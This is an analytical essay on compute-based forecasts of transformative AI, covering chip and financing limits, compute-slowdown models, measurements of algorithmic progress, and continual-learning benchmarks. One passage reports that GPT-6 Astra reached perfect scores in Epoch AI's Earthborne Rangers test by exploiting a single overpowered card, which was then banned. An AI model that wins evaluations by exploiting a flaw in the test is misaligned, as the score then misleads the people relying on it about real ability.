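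Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the limit on AI chip output in 2025 to advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and to high-bandwidth memory. The processors themselves were not in short supply. Manufacturers can expand production of packaging and memory, so the shortage need not be permanent, but until they do, more spending on AI chips mostly raises prices.

A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, a developer planning a site today must commit to about 14 times today's spending (3.5^2.1) before it learns whether the models trained in the meantime were worth their cost. As projects become larger and slower to build, investors have more reason to wait for results.

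### Who will pay for it?

Total capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The Decoder reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow is growing 23 per cent. On those trends, investment would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) found that the cash Amazon had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

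These companies can still borrow, and so can AI developers with much less cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion, including about $34.5 billion for chips. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection, at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. This is good evidence for the next year or two, but it comes from one company whose revenue was growing exceptionally fast, and the guarantees leave much of the risk with its suppliers.

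Spending cannot grow this fast for long. If the leading developers already used most of the world's AI compute and wanted their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, capital spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips improved 1.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

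Cotra's own ceiling for spending on a single run, 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, is now about $330 billion and is also within reach. A data centre of 1.1 gigawatts costs about $35 billion, so if its equipment lasts five years, a nine-month run uses up about $5 billion of that. If the cost of a run grows 3.5-fold a year, it will reach the ceiling in a little over three years. Forecasters can fairly answer nostalgebraist that spending has mattered more than Moore's law so far. But once spending nears its limit, further growth in compute will depend mainly on chip prices.

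### Does slower growth matter?

Compute has to keep growing only until developers have enough to build human-level AI. What happens to chip factories in the 2040s therefore matters far less to forecasters who think this will take ten or a hundred times today's effective compute than to those who think it will take a billion times as much. Alexander thinks the industry is on track to reach human-level AI before Moore's law fails.

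A slowdown would also delay the forecast date rather than rule it out, as long as some input to AI progress keeps growing. Epoch AI expects no sudden "wall" when the developers' share of compute stops rising. Even with constant spending, companies would add chips to their stock for years, each new generation of chips would be better, and researchers could keep training new models. The length of the delay depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress continues at its old pace.

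### The compute-slowdown study

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay increases in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. It assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute available for those experiments, not the number of researchers, limits how fast they find them. Under these assumptions, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

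In their model the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, AC, where C is training compute and A the gain from better algorithms. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments grow in step, then

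growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at roughly constant rates until 2025, so the researchers concluded that γ was constant too. Halving the growth of compute should therefore halve the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the horizon within groups, and 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently developers had trained the models. The evidence covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and there were signs that gains shrink at the top, so they do not consider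 it decisive.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and on the assumption that chips keep improving at the past rate. Compute then grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows. If the gains from compute also shrink with scale, even the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

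In the worked example, much depends on the link between compute and algorithms. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year (3.6-fold from compute and threefold from algorithms) until the start of 2029, when compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, about as fast as chips alone have recently improved.

| From 2029 | Growth in effective compute | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10.7-fold | about 2032 |
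| Compute slows, algorithms do not | 4.5-fold | about 2033 |
| Both slow in proportion | 2.1-fold | about 2037 |

Models have since improved faster than the study projected. Its basic trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, put a one-week horizon in late 2027 or 2028 even without a slowdown, but models reached it in 2026. Epoch AI finds that growth in the time horizon sped up by about 40 per cent in October 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. The training-compute trend shows no comparable jump. The horizon can therefore grow faster without a matching rise in training compute, although reinforcement learning itself uses compute.

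The assumption that compute sets the pace of research can also be disputed. It rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more chips. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent. But that calculation uses the growth of OpenAI's staff, which was 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems could do the same work, the supply of researchers could grow much faster, and a slowdown in compute would cause a shorter delay than the study estimates.

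## Can algorithmic progress be counted as extra compute?

Forecasters who use effective compute count better methods as extra compute. Critics accept that methods improve but doubt that one multiplier can describe the improvement. The early forecasters also set the multiplier much too low.

### How researchers measure it

The usual approach is to fix a level of performance and track how much less compute it takes to reach that level each year. If an old method needs C FLOP and a new one matches it with C′, then

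gain = C / C′

Suppose reaching a given test score took 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 10^22 in 2022. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

How much compute a better algorithm saves depends on the level of performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the kind of network behind the GPT models, with the LSTM, an older kind. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach the lower loss of 2.5. Apparent progress also varies by task. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one, where researchers have already found the obvious savings.

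### Cotra's estimate

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet, the 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed therefore fell about 1.7-fold a year, halving about every 16 months.

She had a little other evidence. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. Someone familiar with a 2013 survey of six other fields told her that its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

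Cotra then assumed slower progress, with efficiency doubling only every two to three years. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so researchers could work on it directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so any savings would have to come from methods developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These were sensible reasons for caution, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

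### Crox's comparison

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's data. The early models had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year. On Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in training compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. (The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence.) In the example with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the new rate gives

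12 / log10(10.7) = 12 / 1.029 ≈ 11.7 years

instead of 21.6. The table corrects the example one step at a time. It takes the early models' algorithmic progress to be 1.3-fold a year, as the essay does, which leaves about 2.8-fold for training compute.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap closes after |
|---|---|---|
| Early models | 3.6-fold | 21.6 years |
| Algorithms at the image-classifier rate, 1.7-fold | 4.8-fold | 17.7 years |
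| Algorithms at Epoch AI's rate, threefold | 8.3-fold | 13.1 years |
| Training compute at Epoch AI's rate as well | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years |

Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for most of the ten-year error. Cotra's downward adjustment added about four years to the error, and her reliance on image classifiers added more.

The essay reports that Davidson's model forecasts human-level AI in 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's post, *Takeoff speeds update*, shows that those numbers only partly explain the date. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. He admitted that this figure was hard to ground in evidence. Together,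 the two changes bring the date to late 2028. The 2030 forecast is his average over three scenarios, the slowest of which ends in 2035.

Correcting the growth rate alone brings Davidson's date forward by five or six years, and the rest of the change depends on a judgment about what current AI can do.

### Newer estimates

The threefold rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Later researchers have mostly found faster progress.

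Comparing models across many years is difficult because most tests become too easy within a few years or even months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) placed models and tests on a single scale so they could compare models that never took the same test. They used estimates of training compute to separate gains due to larger training runs from those due to better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The intervals for different groups of models run from twofold to 50-fold.

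*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, implies much higher gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. It considers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. A commenter on the post objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were responsible for much of the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. Forecasts of transformative AI depend instead on how fast the most efficient developers improve.

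Anson Ho gives an extreme case of this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which would compound to a gain of 5^12 (about 240 million) times in a year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from METR's time horizons. In their data, 1 per cent more effective compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45 per cent, so effective compute has to grow about 14-fold a year for the horizon to double every seven months. After accounting for the growth in training compute, they attributed about 3.5-fold a year to algorithms. Since 2024, however, the horizon has grown about tenfold a year. By the same calculation, effective compute would have had to grow 160-fold a year, and with training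 compute growing fivefold, algorithms would have had to improve 32-fold. It is more likely that the 0.45 figure, which comes from two older model families, does not apply to models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

The next table adds the experimental estimate by Gundlach and colleagues and Anson Ho's own best guess from 2026. The last column shows how long the gap in the example would take to close if training compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

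| Source | Evidence | Algorithmic gain a year | Gap closes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 13.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 11.6 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5-fold | 10.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined test scores | 6-fold | 9.0 years |
| Anson Ho's guess | Review of the estimates | 10-fold | 7.7 years |
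| MIRI | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 5.1 to 6.8 years |

Ho put an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold around his guess. The interval is wide partly because of a criticism Parker Whitfill made of Ho's earlier work, which had assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the analysis attributes some of the gain from methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if developers use extra compute to make up for poor methods. Ho conceded that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

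The fastest rates are also hard to reconcile with the example's requirement of 10^35 FLOP. If algorithms had improved 16- to 60-fold a year since 2020, the gap would have closed between early 2025 and late 2026, but transformative AI has not arrived. Either those rates don't describe the whole period or the requirement is higher.

Forecasters do not even know how much effective compute developers have now. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithmic progress has been threefold a year since 2020, that is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, almost six orders of magnitude short of 10^35. If progress has been tenfold a year, it is equivalent to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP, just over three orders of magnitude short.

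### Do the gains depend on scale?

Counting an algorithmic improvement as a single multiplier on compute makes sense if it saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Some improvements save a larger proportion in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that is equivalent to having twice as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and a thousand times as much at 10^25. A developer who tested it only in small runs would miss most of its value.

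To find out how much past progress was of this kind, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, such as the way it keeps track of word order. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so although the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiply to 21.7-fold, the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

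The researchers then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The improvements made since the first transformers helped small and large models about equally. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with compute. When the researchers extended these trends to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers was worth a factor of 352.
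- Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended was worth 3.7.
- Everything else was worth 2.6.

The 2024 analysis put the total gain from algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

On this account, much of the measured progress came from training the same invention at ever larger scale. As developers increased compute about fourfold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown 63 per cent a year even if nobody had improved the transformer. When the same series of models is compared with an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, it shows no yearly progress.

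A forecaster needs to know how much algorithms have improved on the methods of the base year. The leading language models were already transformers by 2020, so a forecast that starts from that year should not count their growing advantage over LSTMs as new progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have been worth perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. Spread over eight years, that is about 1.3-fold a year, the same as Cotra assumed. Her estimate may have been about right for learning algorithms in the narrow sense, but wrong overall because so much of the gain came from other sources.

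Scale-dependent gains also make it impossible to separate the two factors in effective compute. If the algorithmic gain grows as C^s, then effective compute grows as

C × C^s = C^(1+s)

and this part of algorithmic progress stops as soon as training compute stops growing. In the comparison with LSTMs, s is about 0.35. Crox listed a similar worry among the weaknesses of his update, noting that algorithms might act more like an exponent on compute than a multiplier.

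The experiments behind this argument were small, so Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated by four orders of magnitude or more. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. They did not test different training data, and their account ends in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

Davidson replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the distortion is probably small in the figures AI companies use. He assumes that a company compares each new model with its methods from about a year earlier, so compute has not had time to grow much. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, a measured gain of 3.3-fold. At the old scale of 10^25 FLOP, the gain would be 2.5-fold,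 because the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new ones.

That correction is much smaller than the one for a comparison with LSTMs. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, though, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

### Better data

Besides scale, better training data may explain the large measured gains. Ho pointed out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that, but their training data are very different. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

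This explanation also conflicts with some of the measurements. Some researchers who tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the best new dataset was about ten times better. Ho thinks both scale and data matter, but he favours data as the explanation for the most recent gains because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

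If data explain much of the progress, effective compute can mislead a forecaster when developers use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, which makes this look like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but this does not show that a developer could get the same reduction when trying to build something more capable than any existing model.

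The multiplier also understates the importance of the data supply. Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may come from expert-written problems and carefully chosen text. If so, a shortage of such data would slow that progress even while researchers kept inventing better algorithms.

### Kaplan's account

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published internal figures of a kind that companies rarely disclose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

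A total below 10^26 FLOP is less than a fifth of what Grok 4 used a year earlier. A Claude model that advanced the frontier with so little compute cannot owe any of its lead over Grok 4 to a larger training run. This is strong evidence that the trend in the size of the largest known training run has become a poor guide to progress. It also suggests that outside researchers have underestimated algorithmic progress, because they rely on public compute estimates. If they overestimated a 2026 model's compute threefold but were right about a 2024 model's, they would understate the yearly algorithmic gain by a factor of about 1.7.

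The figures cover one company, and "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the figures are consistent with the company's largest models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the smaller models learned partly from the output of larger ones, their totals would also leave out some of the compute behind their abilities.

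Kaplan's post also bears on whether effective compute is a single quantity. The loss from the first stage of training does not reflect reinforcement learning, so the two can give different pictures of the same models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, with capability measured on an index built from many tests:

| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
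| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o1, progress was zero when measured by loss but large when measured by capability score. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so no single figure for effective compute can rank the two models correctly on both measures. A forecaster therefore has to choose one measure and use it for both the requirement and the growth rate. Gains from reinforcement learning, however useful, do not bring a model closer to the Direct Approach's loss threshold.

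### Is the forecast still compute-based?

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied about a fifth of the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected, and just under half in the figures Crox used. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 METR forecast by Thomas Kwa, starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so algorithms supply almost two thirds of the growth. Critics can fairly ask why this counts as a compute-based forecast, since most of the growth now comes from researchers' success, which is harder to predict than spending on chips. Kwa lists how to measure algorithmic progress as one of his two main uncertainties.

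The forecasters reply that research needs compute. Many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms contributed most to the recent gains. Cotra treated compute and algorithmic progress as separate trends, but Davidson's model, GATE and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* all include the compute used for experiments as an input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues made it the only input, which is why a slowdown in compute growth delays their forecast so much.

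Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in between:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by about 46 per cent (2^0.55), and doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate. Doubling it with no extra compute would take about 3.5 times as much labour. METR had attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute as well, and that AI's share falls below half once the calculation allows for this.

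This reply keeps the link between compute and progress but changes which compute forecasters should count. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a company's research compute. The largest training run could then stay the same size for years while experiments grew and methods improved. Forecasters would need to know how companies divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) begins to report this for one company.

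The link may also weaken as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could then speed up without much growth in training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In Tadepalli's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra compute would make software progress about 13 times faster. If experiments are as indispensable as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the extra labour would make no difference.

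## Will new methods or missing abilities upset the forecast?

Estimates of algorithmic progress describe how fast researchers are improving the methods they already use. Yudkowsky thinks compute-based forecasts put transformative AI too late, because researchers will switch to a method that needs less compute before anyone can afford the brute-force one. Other critics think the forecasts put it too early, because today's models lack abilities that no amount of scaling will give them.

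### The argument from new methods

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers, like shoppers, do not choose the option that costs the most and arrives last. Cotra's median of 2050 implied that researchers would still be scaling up the methods of 2020 three decades later, and he thought thirty years was long enough for big changes in such a busy field. If AI arrived much sooner, by methods researchers already knew, the forecast would be wrong anyway. He expected developers to take "an algorithmically different approach", which would use compute in ways that Cotra had not imagined.

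Cotra's model assumes that the compute requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky found that rate inadequate and applied it to the past to show why. The rate implies that methods from before 2017, the year of the transformer, could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and that 2006 methods could have produced a professional-level Go player with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough check of the GPT-2 example. If their trend holds, an LSTM at GPT-2's scale would have needed more than 200 times as much compute as a transformer. The researchers extrapolated from very small models, but the true factor is unlikely to be anywhere near two.

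A steady average can therefore hide large jumps. But even a 200-fold jump is only 2.3 orders of magnitude. It would move the date in the worked example about four years earlier if growth is 3.6-fold a year, and just over two years earlier if it is 10.7-fold.

Some new methods also become part of ordinary progress. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave the example of mixture-of-experts, in which developers build a model from many smaller networks, though he did not expect it to lead anywhere. Genewein and colleagues now list it among recent gains in compute efficiency, because it lets developers build models with a trillion parameters at a manageable cost. Forecasters could treat it as one more efficiency multiplier.

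A multiplier cannot describe a method that makes something possible for the first time. Cotra recognized this. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander quotes her distinction between steady improvements and a "breakthrough" that makes training a transformative model feasible when it had been practically impossible. He also restates Yudkowsky's case as an either/or argument: AI will come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because someone finds a replacement. Suppose a forecaster gives scaling a 40 per cent chance of success by 2040, and thinks that if it fails there is a 30 per cent chance that a new method will have succeeded by then. The total is

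0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58 per cent

Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, although so far deep learning has progressed faster than Cotra expected and no other method has replaced it. The argument indicates which way to move a forecast, but not to what date. Yudkowsky concedes that hardly anyone could have predicted which method would come next, and Genewein and colleagues call true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, so the 30 per cent in the example can only be a guess.

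### What might be missing

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models lack the ability to keep learning. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters when training ends. After a month of work at a company, everything the model has learned there is in its notes or in the text it can still read. Sutton says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, that all learning is continual and that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any model or simulator of it, so an AI has to keep correcting its picture of the world.

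The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network has already learned. Sutton considers it "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. If they succeed, they will have shown both that scaling language models was not enough and that Yudkowsky was right to expect a more efficient method. The missing-ability objection therefore does not always imply a later date.

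François Chollet's objection concerns how efficiently AI learns. He co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on unfamiliar problems and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his older claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because the industry had concentrated on language models.

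Language models train on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read three or four words a second for 32 years, without sleeping, would read about 5 billion tokens. Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion, more than 7,000 times as many. The comparison is not entirely fair, since people also learn from their senses and start with a brain shaped by evolution. Models are very inefficient at learning from scratch, but a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so it may learn additional tasks much more efficiently.

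A related objection is that models can recombine existing concepts but cannot form new ones. The commenter who wanted to give a model only what Newton knew was proposing to test this. Recent mathematical proofs by AI weaken the objection, but a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

### Evidence on learning from experience

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much AI systems improve with experience. In one of their six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. They compare each system's score with the score it gets when it sees every question afresh:

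gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history kept in its context (the text a model can read while it works), gained 25.4 per cent. The same model gained only 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, a dedicated memory system and the most expensive one in the test, gained 8.6 per cent. Systems often stuck with an early mistake even after feedback had shown it was wrong. The models did learn something without any change to their parameters, but it is hard to say how far they fell short, because nobody knows the best possible way to learn most of the tasks.

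Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found almost no learning in a harder test. Models played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times. They could take notes, and their goal was to score well in the last fifth of the playthroughs, which left plenty of time to experiment. Their scores did not improve. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. The game's main penalty is the loss of cards from the player's deck. Two leading models lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and 0.6 for an expert. Newer models did better than those of a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

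Three months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts. According to researcher Benjamin Ou's page on Epoch AI's website, it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding that card is impressive, since earlier models had tried few of the possible decks. But the models receive a full list of cards, so a perfect score alone does not show that Astra learned the trick through practice.

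The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests something closer to a job. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five successive assignments, and an AI must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. Giving systems feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems.

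Those totals are low largely because one failure ends the series. If a system passed 75 per cent of the assignments it reached, it would complete all five in about 24 per cent of tasks and pass about 46 per cent of assignments overall, close to the actual results. The results therefore show that long sequences of work remain difficult, but not whether systems failed to learn or just failed to do the work.

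ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, in which AI agents work on long tasks and learn from the results of their actions, also shows rapid improvement. Their learning speed has roughly doubled every three months across generations of models, which would be a 16-fold increase in a year. Getting better during one long task is easier than carrying lessons from one job to the next, so this does not contradict the flat scores in Earthborne Rangers. But it suggests that part of the ability Sutton says is missing improves as developers build better models of the current kind.

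### Learning from few examples

Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has produced some of the strongest evidence against the claim that models need far more practice than people. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, calculated the median number of actions used by those who completed it. It expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even at games that AI could solve.

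That expectation was wrong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the human median on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average. It turned what it saw into compact rules, written in a shorthand it made up as it played. This is a modest form of concept formation, since nobody had told it how the games worked.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player needs to remember what it learns about a game only until that game ends. By contrast, a biologist might spend years deciding which question to ask. The result also does not measure how much text Astra needed during training, so it does not address Chollet's complaint about how much is needed to learn from scratch.

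### How forecasters answer the missing-ability objection

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo replies that people have announced one limit of deep learning after another over the past decade, and researchers have overcome them. That record does not guarantee that they will overcome the next one, and he considers continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible candidates for a real limit. He would not be very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the distance to human level, though he also thinks human level could be a few years away.

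He is not sure that AI needs either ability to automate AI research. A company could collect experience from all the copies of a model that its customers use, which might make up for learning little from each case. It could also update the parameters regularly and let models manage very large collections of files. OpenAI already has an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search its earlier messages and test results. Asawa and colleagues' notepad and memory systems, however, did worse than keeping the whole history. Kokotajlo adds that once AI speeds up research, it should also help find whatever is still missing.

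Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current way of building models is not enough for human-level AI. But they regard continual learning as an extension of that approach, because many researchers are already working on it with the largest models. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for changes such as an entirely new kind of network or a new way of optimising one. On this view, critics may be right that something is missing, but that doesn't mean scaling has reached a dead end.

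Another reply is that compute can be the bottleneck without being the only ingredient. A developer that can spend billions of dollars on a training run can also pay for researchers, data and suitable training tasks. This is a good answer when money can buy the missing ingredient, but not when the missing ingredient is an idea nobody has had. Even then, more compute lets researchers test more ideas.

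A forecaster can also set aside some probability that scaling never suffices. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that the compute required exceeds all her anchors, and Kokotajlo gives a 6 per cent chance that there will still be no AGI in 2050. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2032, and its author then gives a 20 per cent chance that scaling will never work. The chance of transformative AI by 2032 falls to 40 per cent, and the median moves to the year by which the original model gave a 62.5 per cent chance. This is a sensible way to include the objection, so critics who think scaling *might* fail do not necessarily disagree with the forecast.

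### Computation at the time of use

Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are a test case for both objections. OpenAI's o1, the first of them, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This uses compute for every question, whereas the model is trained only once.

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, and writing a token takes about 2N. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 30,000 tokens of reasoning take 6 × 10^15. The longer answer costs 30 times more but leaves the training compute unchanged. Over the model's lifetime, use overtakes training when

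2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D

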